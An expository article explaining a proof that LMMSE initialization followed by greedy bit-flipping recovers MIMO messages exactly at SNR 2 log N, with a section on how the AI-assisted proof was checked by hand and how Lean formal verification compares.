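Each row of H describes one received number. Write r_i for row i, arranged as a column, and let B₋ᵢ be the matrix B calculated without that row. Then define

$$q_i = \frac{2\log N}{N}\,r_i^{\mathsf T}B_{-i}\,r_i.$$

If the entries of the message were Gaussian, B₋ᵢ would describe the uncertainty left after seeing all the other received numbers, and q_i would be the signal variance remaining in measurement i, compared with a noise variance of one. A large q_i means that the receiver can learn a lot from measurement i that it did not already know.

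A standard formula for updating an inverse after adding one row, due to Sherman and Morrison, gives

$$\frac{2\log N}{N}\,r_i^{\mathsf T}B\,r_i = \frac{q_i}{1+q_i}.$$

The matrix B times its own inverse is the identity, whose trace is N. Writing that inverse as I plus one term for each row, and taking the trace, turns this into

$$N = \operatorname{tr}(B) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{q_i}{1+q_i} = \operatorname{tr}(B) + N - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+q_i}.$$

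The N on each side cancels because the channel is square, with as many rows as columns. The result is exact for every channel:

$$\operatorname{tr}(B) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+q_i}.$$

The identity also holds with any other ρ in place of 2 log N. With ρ = 2, the two-bit example has q₁ = 4.8 and q₂ ≈ 0.21, and the sum is 0.17 + 0.83 = 1. Most of the error comes from the weak second row rather than the strong first row.

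Why remove the row at all? Because B already depends on row i, a direct calculation with r_i and B would mix up two dependent quantities. B₋ᵢ depends only on the other rows, so r_i is a fresh Gaussian vector as far as B₋ᵢ is concerned, and the average of r_iᵀB₋ᵢr_i is just tr(B₋ᵢ). Deleting a row also changes the trace very little. It raises it by at most one, since a single equation can pin down at most one direction. Each q_i should therefore be close to (2 log N/N)·tr(B), and putting this into the identity gives an equation with the trace on both sides:

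$$\operatorname{tr}(B) \approx \frac{N}{1 + \frac{2\log N}{N}\operatorname{tr}(B)}.$$

A large trace would mean a lot of uncertainty is left, so each new measurement would be very informative, which would make the trace small. The two sides balance when the trace is about N/√(2 log N).

The method is old. In *Signal Processing in Large Systems*, Couillet and Debbah (2011) use the same steps (remove a row, notice that the trace hardly changes, solve for the trace) to explain Marčenko and Pastur's 1967 theorem on the eigenvalues of large random matrices.

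### Making the bound rigorous

The approximate equation shows what size to expect, and the proof replaces each approximation with an inequality. Let m be the average of tr(B). The rows all have the same distribution, so averaging the exact identity gives m/N = E[1/(1+q₁)]. An upper bound on m only requires that q₁ is rarely too small, since a larger q₁ makes 1/(1+q₁) smaller.

Two things could make q₁ small. First, the trace of B₋₁ could be far below its average. Replacing any one row changes this trace by at most two, so by McDiarmid's inequality, the probability that the trace falls below m/2 is at most e^(−m²/8N). Second, the trace could be typical, but row 1 could point in directions that the other rows already cover well. By a tail bound for Gaussian vectors, the probability that r₁ᵀB₋₁r₁ is less than half the trace is at most e^(−m/32).

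Outside these two cases, q₁ is at least (log N/2N)·m. Inside them, 1/(1+q₁) is still at most one, so they add no more than their probability. Together,

$$\frac{m}{N} \le \frac{1}{1 + \frac{\log N}{2N}\,m} + e^{-m^2/8N} + e^{-m/32}.$$

If m is at most 4√(N log N), it is already smaller than the bound we want once N is large. If m is bigger than that, both exponential terms are at most 1/N² for large N, and what remains gives m² ≤ 2N²/log N + 2. Rounding up generously,

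$$\mathbb{E}\operatorname{tr}(B) \le \frac{2N}{\sqrt{\log N}}.$$

The Marčenko–Pastur theorem gives a more precise answer when ρ stays fixed as N grows. In that case tr(B)/N tends to

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+4\rho}-1}{2\rho},$$

which is also the exact solution of the approximate equation. Setting ρ = 2 log N in this formula suggests that the proven bound is too large by a factor of nearly three. But the theorem does not directly allow this substitution. The error comes mostly from eigenvalues of HᵀH/N smaller than about 1/ρ, and as ρ grows these lie in an ever thinner band next to zero, about which a limit theorem for the whole spectrum says little. Papailiopoulos credits Boaz Nadler with pointing out both the sharper formula and this obstacle. Removing rows directly avoids the difficulty and loses only a constant factor.

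### Why an average is enough

Markov's inequality turns the average into a statement about a typical transmission. A quantity that is never negative can exceed t times its average with probability at most 1/t, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average too high. Here the average number of wrong bits is at most 2N/√(log N). A limit of N/(log N)^(1/4) wrong bits is (log N)^(1/4)/2 times as large, and so

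$$\Pr\left\{\text{more than } \frac{N}{(\log N)^{1/4}} \text{ wrong bits}\right\} \le 2\,(\log N)^{-1/4}.$$

The right side tends to zero, although so slowly that it drops below one only when N is about nine million.

This rate would be too weak for a proof that had to control each bit separately, as an AMP proof might. Here, the first guess only needs to be within a certain distance of the true message, because the flips work from every message within that distance. It doesn't matter which bits are wrong or whether the errors depend on one another. The failure probability also enters the final theorem as a single term in a sum, however many flips follow.

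The exponent 1/4 is arbitrary. Markov's inequality leaves a spare factor of √(log N) to divide between the number of wrong bits and the failure probability, and Papailiopoulos splits it evenly. The factor of 2 in 2 log N doesn't matter at this stage either. With ρ = log N, where ML detection fails, the fraction of wrong bits would still tend to zero by the same argument.

The first guess has far fewer wrong bits than the bound allows. If the leftover interference behaves like Gaussian noise, which is a good approximation in large systems, the Marčenko–Pastur formula predicts about 36 wrong bits at N = 1,000 and about 14,000 at N = 1,000,000, both at ρ = 2 log N. The fraction of wrong bits falls from 3.6% to 1.4%, but their number grows, so rounding the LMMSE estimate without the flips does not achieve exact recovery at this SNR.

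## Why flipping bits reaches the exact message, and why no method works below the threshold

Rounding leaves some wrong bits, and one-bit descent has to correct all of them. Papailiopoulos proves that it does this whenever the SNR is at least 2 log N. He also proves that ML detection itself fails slightly below that level.

### The theorem

Write x for the true message and x̂ for the detector's output. The first half of the theorem is

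$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\ \sup_{x,\ \rho\,\ge\, 2\log N}\ \Pr\{\hat x\neq x\}=0,$$

with a running time of order N³. The supremum runs over all 2^N messages and every SNR in the range, so the failure probability tends to zero even in the worst case. This doesn't mean that one draw of the channel and noise works for every message at once. A draw that is harmless for one message may still cause an error in another.

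For the second half, let s_N be any sequence that tends to infinity more slowly than log N. Then

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\ \sup_{x,\ 0<\rho\,\le\, 2\log N-\log\log N-s_N}\ \Pr\{x \text{ minimizes } f\}=0.$$

In this range, ML detection therefore gets the message wrong with probability tending to one.

### What a wrong message costs

By the same sign symmetry as in the analysis of the first guess, the proof can assume that every true bit is +1.

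Let z be the detector's current message, S the set of positions where z is wrong, and k the number of those positions, which is the Hamming distance from z to the truth. Let v be the sum of the columns of H that belong to S. Each wrong bit is −1 instead of +1, an error of two, so the part of y that z leaves unexplained is w + 2√(ρ/N) v. The true message leaves only w. Subtracting the squared lengths gives the excess cost of the wrong message:

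$$f(z)-f(x)=\frac{4\rho}{N}\|v\|^2+4\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{N}}\;w^{\mathsf T}v.$$

The first term is the penalty for the wrong bits. Since v is a sum of k independent Gaussian columns, its squared length is usually close to Nk, so the penalty is close to 4ρk. The second term comes from the noise and can have either sign. Its typical size is 4√(ρk), much smaller than the penalty when ρk is large.

A positive excess cost is not enough for a detector that looks only one flip ahead. It also needs a single flip that lowers the misfit. Correcting one wrong bit i lowers it by

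$$\Delta_i(z)=4\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{N}}\;h_i^{\mathsf T}w+\frac{8\rho}{N}\,h_i^{\mathsf T}v-\frac{4\rho}{N}\|h_i\|^2.$$

The middle term depends on how column i overlaps with all the other wrong columns, which makes the gains hard to control one at a time. Adding them up over S collects all the overlaps into one squared length:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i(z)=4\left[\frac{\rho}{N}\Big(2\|v\|^2-\sum_{i\in S}\|h_i\|^2\Big)+\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{N}}\;w^{\mathsf T}v\right].$$

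Suppose this sum is at least ak. Then the average gain over the k wrong bits is at least a, so correcting at least one of them gains at least a. The detector flips the bit with the largest gain among all N bits, so its next flip also gains at least a, provided a is at least 1/N, the gain below which the detector stops.

Subtracting the first formula from the last one shows what could go wrong:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i(z)=\big[f(z)-f(x)\big]+\frac{4\rho}{N}\Big(\|v\|^2-\sum_{i\in S}\|h_i\|^2\Big).$$

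If the wrong columns were perpendicular, the last bracket would be zero, and any message that fits worse than the truth would have a good flip. But columns that point in opposing directions can partly cancel, which makes v short and the bracket negative.

Flipping bits can leave every bit wrong, as a three-bit example shows. In this example, √(ρ/N) = 1, there is no noise, and the channel has columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0.5). The correct message is (1, 1, 1), so the message (−1, −1, 1) has two wrong bits, and its misfit is 8. Correcting either one would lower the misfit to 4, but flipping the third bit, which is correct, lowers it to 1. The detector therefore flips the third bit. All three bits are now wrong, but the misfit is small because the three columns add up to (0, 0, 0.5) and the errors nearly cancel. Any further flip would raise the misfit to 5 or 8, so the detector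 stops.

### A bound for every path at once

For large random channels, such cancellation is extremely unlikely for any set of columns fixed in advance, and so is noise large enough to offset the penalty. But the detector uses H and y to choose each flip, so the messages it visits aren't fixed in advance. They depend on the same channel and noise over which these probabilities are calculated.

The same problem arises with coin tosses. One person has about a one in a million chance of tossing twenty heads in a row, but if a million people try, someone will probably do it, and a search for long streaks will find that person. In the same way, a search for low misfit tends to find the wrong messages that happen to fit well because of the noise. A 2008 analysis of this kind of detector by Mohammed, Chockalingam and Rajan lacked a bound that covers this effect.

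Papailiopoulos deals with it by proving that every message in a large neighborhood of the truth behaves well at the same time, so it doesn't matter which path the detector takes. The proof uses the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of many bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The events don't have to be independent, but the sum has to be small, so the probability of each event must be well below one divided by the number of events.

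The neighborhood contains every message with at most 4N/(log N)^(1/4) wrong bits. That is four times as many as the first guess is allowed, because the number of errors can rise during the descent. (Until N has more than 110 digits, this limit exceeds N, so the "neighborhood" contains every message.)

The proof splits the neighborhood by the number of wrong bits because no single estimate works across all of it. The table gives the bounds that hold for all messages at once with probability tending to one, ignoring rounding to whole numbers. Here ε = (log N)^(−5/4), which tends to zero. The noise row gives the size of √(ρ/N) wᵀv, a term that would cancel the typical penalty if it reached −ρk.

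| | Near the truth | Far from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wrong bits, k | 1 to N/(log N)³ | N/(log N)³ to 4N/(log N)^(1/4) |
| Squared length of v | (1 − ε)Nk to (1 + ε)Nk | 0.75Nk to 1.25Nk |
| Noise, at most | (1 − 4ε)ρk | ρk/8 |
| Excess cost | 12ερk to 8ρk | 2.5ρk to 5.5ρk |
| Largest available gain, at least | 4ερ | ρ/2 |

### Far from the truth

Loose estimates are enough here. For one fixed set of wrong bits, the chance that the squared length of v falls outside the range in the table is at most 2e^(−N/128). Messages in the neighborhood have only a vanishing fraction of wrong bits, so the logarithm of the number of such messages grows more slowly than N. The sum of these probabilities over the neighborhood therefore tends to zero.

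The noise bound needs a closer count. Given a typical channel, the noise term is Gaussian with variance at most 1.25ρk, so the chance that it exceeds ρk/8 is at most

$$2e^{-\rho k/160}\le 2N^{-k/80}\qquad\text{for }\rho\ge 2\log N.$$

Because k is more than N/(log N)³, the number of ways to choose k wrong bits is at most

$$\binom{N}{k}\le\left(\frac{eN}{k}\right)^k\le\big(e(\log N)^3\big)^k.$$

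For each wrong bit, the count therefore grows by a factor of at most e(log N)³, while the failure probability falls by a factor of N^(1/80). Any positive power of N eventually outgrows any power of log N, so the sum tends to zero, but it becomes small only at the enormous N mentioned earlier.

The rest is substitution into the two exact formulas. The excess cost is at least 4(3/4 − 1/8)ρk, or 2.5ρk. The summed gains are at least

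$$4\left(2\cdot\tfrac34-\tfrac54-\tfrac18\right)\rho k=\tfrac12\,\rho k,$$

so correcting some wrong bit gains at least ρ/2.

### Near the truth, where the constant 2 comes from

When k is small, there are about N^k/k! ways to choose k wrong bits. A failure probability of N^(−k/80) for each choice is far too large for a union bound to work. Even for k = 1, the bound would add N probabilities of size N^(−1/80), for a total of N^(79/80).

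Near the truth, the proof therefore has to use almost all the room available and allow noise that cancels nearly the entire penalty. Complete cancellation needs a Gaussian variable to fall below −√(ρk), which has probability Q(√(ρk)). If ρ = c log N, multiplying by the number of sets gives approximately

$$\frac{N^k}{k!}\;Q\!\left(\sqrt{ck\log N}\right)\approx\frac{N^{k(1-c/2)}}{k!\,\sqrt{2\pi ck\log N}}.$$

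Each additional wrong bit multiplies the number of choices by about N and the Gaussian tail by N^(−c/2). When c is above 2, a negative power of N is left over and the total vanishes easily. When c is below 2, the term for k = 1 already grows with N. At c = 2, the powers of N cancel exactly, and what remains is

$$\frac{1}{k!\,\sqrt{4\pi k\log N}}.$$

Summed over all k, this is about 0.42/√(log N), which tends to zero slowly and is still about 0.11 at N = 1,000,000. The factorial keeps the sum over k finite, and the square root makes it tend to zero. The exponential bound of Hassibi and colleagues lacked this square root.

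This calculation assumes that the squared length of v is exactly Nk. A 25% error didn't matter farther out, but here it would make the calculation fail. If the squared length could be as large as 1.25Nk, the tail would shrink only to about N^(−0.8k), and multiplying by the number of sets would give N^(0.2k), which grows with N.

Papailiopoulos therefore proves that the relative error is at most ε = (log N)^(−5/4) for every set near the truth. For an error of (log N)^(−b), b has to meet two conditions. The error changes the exponent k log N by roughly k(log N)^(1−b), which the factorial can offset only if b is at least 1. The chance that one set violates the bound is about e^(−N/(8(log N)^(2b))), and this chance multiplied by the number of sets has to be small. The logarithm of that number is of order N log log N/(log N)³, so b has to be below 3/2, and he takes the midpoint, 5/4.

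The noise bound leaves a gap of 4ε below full cancellation. Errors in the lengths of v and the individual columns use up three of those four, as the formula for the summed gains shows:

$$4\big[2(1-\varepsilon)-(1+\varepsilon)-(1-4\varepsilon)\big]\rho k=4\varepsilon\rho k.$$

Correcting some wrong bit therefore gains at least 4ερ. At ρ = 2 log N, this bound is 8/(log N)^(1/4), which shrinks as N grows but stays far above the floor of 1/N for large N.

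With these margins included, the union bound over the noise is at most 2(e² − 1)/√(log N), or about 12.8/√(log N), given a typical channel. The derivation requires e^(9/(log N)^(1/4)) to be at most 2, which holds only when N has more than 12,000 digits. Tighter estimates could surely reduce that, but as written the proof gives no guarantee for antenna arrays of realistic size.

Higher SNRs need no separate proof, because any channel and noise that satisfy the bounds at SNR ρ = 2 log N also satisfy them at every higher SNR. The product wᵀv does not depend on ρ, while the largest value the proof allows for it grows in proportion to √ρ.

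### How the descent reaches the truth

With probability tending to one, the first guess is good enough and all the bounds in the table hold, because the failure probabilities of the separate parts have a sum that tends to zero. The rest of the argument involves no probability and applies to any channel and noise that meet these conditions.

Every message in the neighborhood except the true one has a flip that gains well over 1/N, so none of these other messages is a local minimum. Local minima may still lie farther out, which would fit the simulations by Hassibi and colleagues, where large random channels always seemed to have at least one. The detector therefore has to stay inside the neighborhood.

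The detector flips whichever bit reduces the misfit most. Flipping some wrong bit always reduces it, but flipping a correct bit may reduce it more, as in the three-bit example. The number of errors can therefore rise for a while, so the proof can't assume that every flip corrects an error. Instead, it uses the fact that the misfit falls with every flip to limit where the path can go.

Write A for N/(log N)^(1/4), the number of wrong bits allowed in the first guess. The excess cost is at most 8ρ per wrong bit, so the path starts at an excess cost of at most 8ρA. At the edge of the neighborhood, with 4A wrong bits, the excess cost is at least

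$$\tfrac52\,\rho\cdot 4A=10\,\rho A.$$

Each flip changes the number of wrong bits by exactly one, so the detector could leave the neighborhood only by passing through a message at its edge. Every message there has a higher misfit than the starting point, and the detector never accepts a flip that raises the misfit, so it stays inside. The factor of four in the neighborhood's size ensures that the misfit at the edge is high enough for this argument. With a factor of three, the misfit there would be guaranteed to reach only 7.5ρA, which is below the upper limit on the starting misfit.

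Since the detector stays in the neighborhood, it cannot stop at a wrong message, because there is always a flip with a large enough gain. Nor can it go on correcting and reintroducing errors forever. It starts with an excess cost of at most 8ρA, each flip from a wrong message removes at least 4ερ, and the excess cost stays positive until it reaches the truth. The number of flips is therefore at most about

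$$\frac{8\rho A}{4\varepsilon\rho}=\frac{8N/(\log N)^{1/4}}{4/(\log N)^{5/4}}=2N\log N.$$

Rounding to whole numbers raises this slightly, but for large N it remains below 4N log N. The detector's cap of 4N⌈log₂ N⌉ is higher, because log₂ N is about 1.44 times the natural logarithm. Once the detector reaches the true message, flipping any one bit would raise the misfit, so it stops and returns that message.

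The bound on the number of flips is probably very loose. A typical correction lowers the cost by about 4ρ, and the starting excess cost is about 4ρ per wrong bit, so the detector should usually need roughly one flip for each error in the first guess. The factor of log N comes from assuming that every flip lowers the cost by only the smallest guaranteed amount.

### Why ML detection fails below the threshold

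To show that ML detection fails, it is enough to find one message that fits better than the true one. Papailiopoulos looks only at the N messages that differ from the truth in a single bit. By the earlier one-bit calculation, each fits better with probability of about Q(√ρ), so the expected number that do is

$$N\,Q(\sqrt\rho)\approx\frac{N e^{-\rho/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi\rho}}.$$

Now put ρ = 2 log N − log log N − s. The exponential becomes √(log N) e^(s/2)/N, and the square root in the denominator is close to √(4π log N). Everything that depends on N cancels, leaving

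$$N\,Q(\sqrt\rho)\approx\frac{e^{s/2}}{\sqrt{4\pi}}\approx 0.28\,e^{s/2}.$$

The expected number is about 0.28 at s = 0, about 1 at s = 2.5 and about 42 at s = 10. It grows without limit if s does, however slowly s grows.

A large expected number of such messages doesn't prove that one usually exists. There could be none most of the time and a huge number on rare occasions. This is a concern here because all N comparisons involve the same noise vector w.

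Holding w fixed removes the problem. Each comparison then depends only on its own column of H, and the columns are independent. If each comparison goes wrong with probability p, the chance that none does is

$$(1-p)^N\le e^{-Np}.$$

The proof bounds p from below using the component of column i in the direction of w, which is a standard normal variable. The neighbor fits better when this component is below roughly −√ρ. Papailiopoulos counts only a strip of width 1/√ρ just beyond that point and uses the lowest density in it, which gives about Q(√ρ)/e. An unusually long column could invalidate this condition, but that happens with probability at most 2e^(−√N/8), which is negligible next to p.

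Losing a factor of e hardly matters, because Np is still at least about 0.10e^(s/2), so the chance that no neighbor fits better is at most about e^(−0.10e^(s/2)) for large N. With s = 10, this bound is around two in ten million.

The argument extends to lower SNRs by using the same draw of the channel and noise. When ρ falls, the penalty for a wrong bit shrinks in proportion to ρ, but the noise term shrinks only in proportion to √ρ. So a neighbor that fits better than the true message at one SNR also fits better at every lower SNR.

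### Why no other detector does better

ML detection fails in this range, and Papailiopoulos uses a standard argument in Appendix A to show that every other method fails too. If the sender picks one of the 2^N messages uniformly at random, no detector beats ML detection on average. Below the threshold, ML detection's chance of being right tends to zero, so every other detector's average success probability does too, even if the detector has unlimited computing time or makes random choices.

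The result concerns the average message or the worst one, because a detector can always do well on one particular message. For example, a detector that always returns all +1s, whatever signal it receives, is right whenever the sender sends that message. If a detector's average success probability tends to zero, then its failure probability tends to one for at least one message.

The same comparison also shows that ML detection succeeds when ρ is at least 2 log N. In that range the two-step detector's failure probability tends to zero, and ML detection does at least as well on average. Because of the channel's sign symmetry, ML detection has the same failure probability for every message, so that probability tends to zero for each one. This includes an SNR of exactly 2 log N, which the condition from Hassibi and colleagues did not cover. The descent argument alone would not prove that ML detection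 succeeds, because it covers only messages in the neighborhood, and one outside it might fit better than the true message.

### The window that the theorem leaves undecided

The theorem does not cover SNRs between 2 log N − log log N − s_N and 2 log N. This gap has width log log N + s_N, which becomes negligible relative to 2 log N as N grows, so ML detection and the fast detector both have a threshold of 2 log N to first order.

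The window is also small at realistic sizes. At N = 1,000,000, 2 log N is 27.6 and log log N is 2.6, so the log log N part of the window runs from 25.0 to 27.6, or about 0.4 decibels. The term s_N has no particular value at a given N, because it can grow as slowly as one likes.

The one-bit calculation suggests that the number of better-fitting neighbors approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.28e^(s/2), because the N comparisons are independent when the noise is held fixed and each rarely goes wrong. At s = 0, the chance of at least one such neighbor would be about 25%, and ML detection would fail at least that often no matter how large N became. Its failure probability could approach zero only if ρ exceeded 2 log N − log log N by an amount that grows without limit.

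Above that level but below 2 log N, the expected number of better-fitting neighbors tends to zero, and ML detection probably succeeds. It is harder to tell whether the two-step detector does too, because its proof adds up failure probabilities over all small sets of wrong bits, and that sum no longer tends to zero when ρ is a little below 2 log N. With ρ = 2 log N − log log N, for example, the estimated number of bad pairs grows like √(log N). Many of those pairs probably come from the same few unlucky bits, so the sum may greatly overstate the chance of failure, but a proof would have to account for the overlap.

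For box relaxation, Hu and Lu worked out the transition at this level of detail and found that the probability of perfect recovery follows a Gumbel distribution, which usually describes the largest of many random values. The Poisson estimate for ML detection has the same form, since the chance that no neighbor fits better is approximately e^(−0.28e^(s/2)).

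## How the proof was checked by hand instead of by computer

One careless estimate can break a proof with so little slack near the threshold. Papailiopoulos had one model look for errors in the other's proof, had both rewrite the argument until he could follow it, and then read the result from start to finish. He decided against a computer check in Lean, although other groups were choosing one that summer, including OpenAI, which released Lean versions of its ten August proofs (Willison (2026)).

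### One model's audit of the other

GPT-5.6 found gaps in Fable 5's proof, so the audit was useful. But it may have missed other errors, and the repaired proof doesn't show how many.

Two reviewers can estimate the number of errors in a text by checking it separately and comparing their lists. If one finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* errors are on both lists, the total is roughly *ab/c*. With lists of 10 and 8 errors and 6 in common, the estimate is about 13, of which the reviewers have found 12. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Papailiopoulos does not appear to have published any such lists, so nobody else can make this estimate for his proof.

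Two other projects from the same summer give a rough idea of how well models check proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes the first, in which many Claude agents worked in parallel. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent was relying on a claim that certain functions have coefficients with bounded denominators. After another agent objected, the first worked through an example, found ever higher powers of a prime p in the denominators, and dropped its planned proof. All these agents were Claude, so a checker can be useful even when it comes from the same company as the prover.

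Using more than one model does not guarantee correctness either. In the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who helps maintain Lean's mathematics library, describes giving Fable and ChatGPT some classic papers on group schemes and having them write an exposition of the theory together. He read the result and passed it to Logos, a company with a tool for translating mathematics into Lean. Logos reported that one claim was false and supplied an explicit counterexample. The models had described a standard construction incorrectly, and Buzzard had missed the error.

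That is uncomfortably close to what happened with the MIMO proof, where models from the same two companies worked on one text and a human expert read it afterwards. Papailiopoulos presumably read it more carefully than someone skimming background material, since his name was going on the theorem. But neither case shows how often models miss errors, or whether a different model catches more than a second copy of the same one. A fair test would be to plant known errors in a set of proofs and give the same proofs to both kinds of checker.

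### A text that a person could check

The simplified proof replaced the one GPT-5.6 had audited. Each round of rewriting could remove an error or introduce a new one, so the early audit is weak evidence about the final version. The models presumably found some mistakes while rewriting each other's arguments, but Papailiopoulos explicitly reports only his own check of the finished proof.

He organized the paper to make this kind of reading easier. A roadmap before the formal proof has three panels, which cover the first guess, the misfit near the truth and the descent. He labeled each step with the number of the lemma that proves it, so a reader who doubts a step can go straight to its proof. The descent uses no probability, and having its own panel keeps it separate from the parts that do.

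The list of standard inequalities does a similar job. Each of its seven entries has a label, and later steps refer back to them. One entry concerns a list g of independent standard normal numbers and a fixed symmetric matrix M with eigenvalues between 0 and 1:

$$\Pr\left\{g^{\mathsf T}Mg<\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}M\right\}\le e^{-\operatorname{tr}(M)/16}.$$

Papailiopoulos derives it in two lines from a published bound by Laurent and Massart. That bound puts gᵀMg above

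$$\operatorname{tr}M-2\sqrt{t\operatorname{tr}(M^2)}$$

except with probability e^(−t). Because the eigenvalues are at most one, tr(M²) is at most tr(M), and setting t = tr(M)/16 makes the subtracted term at most half the trace.

The analysis of the first guess uses this inequality with M = B₋₁, the matrix calculated without the first row of the channel. To check that step, a reader has to confirm that row 1 is independent of B₋₁, that the eigenvalues of B₋₁ lie in the right range, and that its trace is at least m/2 in the case being considered. The failure probability is then at most e^(−m/32). The check does not require the matrix analysis that had made the first repaired proof unreadable to him.

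The questions before the lemmas also help a checker by showing what each lemma is for, so the checker can notice when one proves slightly less than the next step requires. For example, the section on the first guess starts with the one fact that the descent will need and works backward through what would be enough to prove it, until only the size of a trace is left to establish.

Papailiopoulos also marks places where a plausible shortcut would be wrong, such as calculating with a row of H and the full matrix B. In the proof that ML detection fails, he explains that a small error term depends only on N and the chosen SNR, not on the noise vector held fixed at that step. This allows one bound to cover all typical noise vectors.

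The phrase "for all sufficiently large N" appears repeatedly in the proof, and each use leaves a small calculation to the reader. In the bound on the trace, one comparison needs 2 log N ≤ √N, which holds from N = 75 onward, and another needs N ≥ 256 log N, which holds from about N = 1,940. These calculations are easy, but there are many of them, and a tired reader may accept one without checking it.

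### The outside readers

Papailiopoulos thanks only one person, Jy-yong Sohn, for reading a draft, and it was an early one. Mahdi Soltanolkotabi talked with Papailiopoulos about AMP and the difference between guarantees for a fixed message and guarantees for all messages at once. David Tse stressed that the problem leaves out error-correcting codes. Hassibi offered encouragement and asked about extensions and the random-walk approach.

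The public comments by Montanari, Krzakala and Zdeborová helped with the comparison to earlier work, which is separate from checking the new lemmas. Boaz Nadler's remark about the Marčenko–Pastur formula shows that he had considered at least the trace bound.

Papailiopoulos does not credit any of these people with checking the proof line by line, and his acknowledgments mention no journal referees. With so many experts interested, it is more likely that someone would have noticed a glaring mistake, but they could much more easily have missed a wrong exponent deep in the argument.

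### What Lean checks

A proof in Lean is written in a formal language. Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the software, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and theorems it has already accepted. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Most projects build on Mathlib, a large community library that defines standard objects such as matrices, groups and probability measures.

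This would catch an error that appears in the literature on MIMO detection. Papailiopoulos points out that Mohammed, Chockalingam and Rajan, in their 2008 analysis, proved a statement about any message fixed in advance and then applied it to the message their detector returned, which depends on the noise.

In Lean, the first statement would have the form "for every message d, the probability that d causes trouble is small". One can substitute any particular message for d, but not a message that changes with the noise, because the noise is a variable only inside the probability. Lean's kernel would have rejected the step, even though it looked natural in English.

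noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three things that the kernel does not cover. First, someone can add an axiom, which amounts to assuming a fact instead of proving it. Mathlib needs only three standard ones, and a single command lists every axiom behind a theorem. Shortcuts are the second problem. The word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and some commands hand part of the checking to the compiler, a much larger piece of software than the kernel. Both are fairly easy to detect. The third is harder, because the kernel cannot tell whether the formal statement means what the English one means. A mistake there produces no error message.

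### His reason for refusing, and the usual reply

The third problem is the one that put Papailiopoulos off. According to QbitAI, he reasoned that the translation into Lean could contain mistakes, and that he could not have found them because he does not know Lean.

Such mistakes do occur. In September 2025, Lean users discussed Gauss, an AI system that had helped formalize a strong version of the prime number theorem. One participant listed "misformalization" among the sources of trouble, along with proof steps that were too large and informal statements that were incorrect (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

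Lean users usually answer this worry by saying that a person needs to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses. The kernel checks everything between those and the axioms, however ugly it is. If a model mistranslates a lemma along the way, either the proof fails because the lemma is false or useless, or the proof succeeds and the final theorem is still correct.

A Lean proof can be quick to check, as Buzzard's post shows. In July 2026 a colleague sent him a 12-page PDF with a counterexample that OpenAI's model Sol had found to a 60-year-old question of Grothendieck's. Buzzard replied that he was not reading informal mathematics written by AI and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he heard that Fable had produced one with 1,076 lines. He scanned it for harmful code, since a Lean file can run commands on the reader's computer. Then, in less than five minutes, he confirmed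 that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it really claimed a counterexample, and that the proof compiled.

Buzzard and Papailiopoulos made opposite choices because each insisted on a form of proof he could judge for himself. Buzzard needed only five minutes because he has spent nine years with Lean and his statement used no new definitions.

The Fermat project, the most extreme case, started on August 7, two days before QbitAI reported the MIMO proof, and took about eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged the agents, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line goal. Claude produced 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. The final proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Anthropic also lists two independent external checkers.

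Nobody could read all of that, but nobody has to in order to trust the result, because the statement being proved is simple: for n greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A reader needs to know what whole numbers and powers are, and Mathlib has had definitions of both for years.

Lean would not have given Papailiopoulos an understanding of the proof, though. Terence Tao, quoted in a November discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), observed that a machine-generated proof can pass every test and still lack the insight people gain while working on a proof. After a week of simplification, Papailiopoulos could explain why the threshold is 2 log N and what each lemma contributes. That understanding was probably worth the effort, whether or not a computer also checked the proof.

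### How hard would this theorem be to read in Lean?

A formal statement of the MIMO theorem would take more reading than one of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathlib already defines matrices and normal distributions, but somebody would have to define the channel and the detector from scratch.

| Part of the statement | What a reader would have to check |
|---|---|
| Channel and noise | All entries are independent normal variables with variance one, and the signal has the factor √(ρ/N) |
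| Detector | The LMMSE formula, the rounding rule, the choice of flip, the minimum gain of 1/N and the cap on flips |
| Exact recovery | The failure probability tends to zero uniformly over all messages and all ρ ≥ 2 log N |
| Failure of ML detection | The true message competes with all 2^N messages, and s_N grows more slowly than log N |
| Running time | The definition of an operation, and how the count applies to the detector |

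Apart from the running time, this probably takes about a page of Lean. A page is much easier to read than a thirty-page proof, but the page could still contain serious mistakes.

A formal statement of the theorem could get the noise variance wrong. Engineers often work with complex signals, where noise of variance 1 splits into a real and an imaginary part with variance 1/2 each. If a model followed that convention and gave the real noise in this theorem a variance of 1/2, the actual SNR would be twice ρ, and the condition ρ ≥ 2 log N would mean an SNR of at least 4 log N. The kernel would then accept a proof of exact recovery at an SNR where box relaxation had already achieved it in 2020.

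Trying to prove the other half of the theorem would expose this mistake, as long as both halves used the same definition of the channel. With the weaker noise, ML detection would succeed at some SNRs where it must fail for the theorem to be true, so no correct proof would exist. Similarly, noise that was too strong would make the recovery half false.

The order of the quantifiers (the phrases "for every" and "there exists") is more dangerous. Written out in full, exact recovery means that for every ε > 0 there is an N₀ such that

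$$\Pr\{\hat x\ne x\}\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all }N\ge N_0,\ \text{all }x\in\{\pm1\}^N\text{ and all }\rho\ge 2\log N.$$

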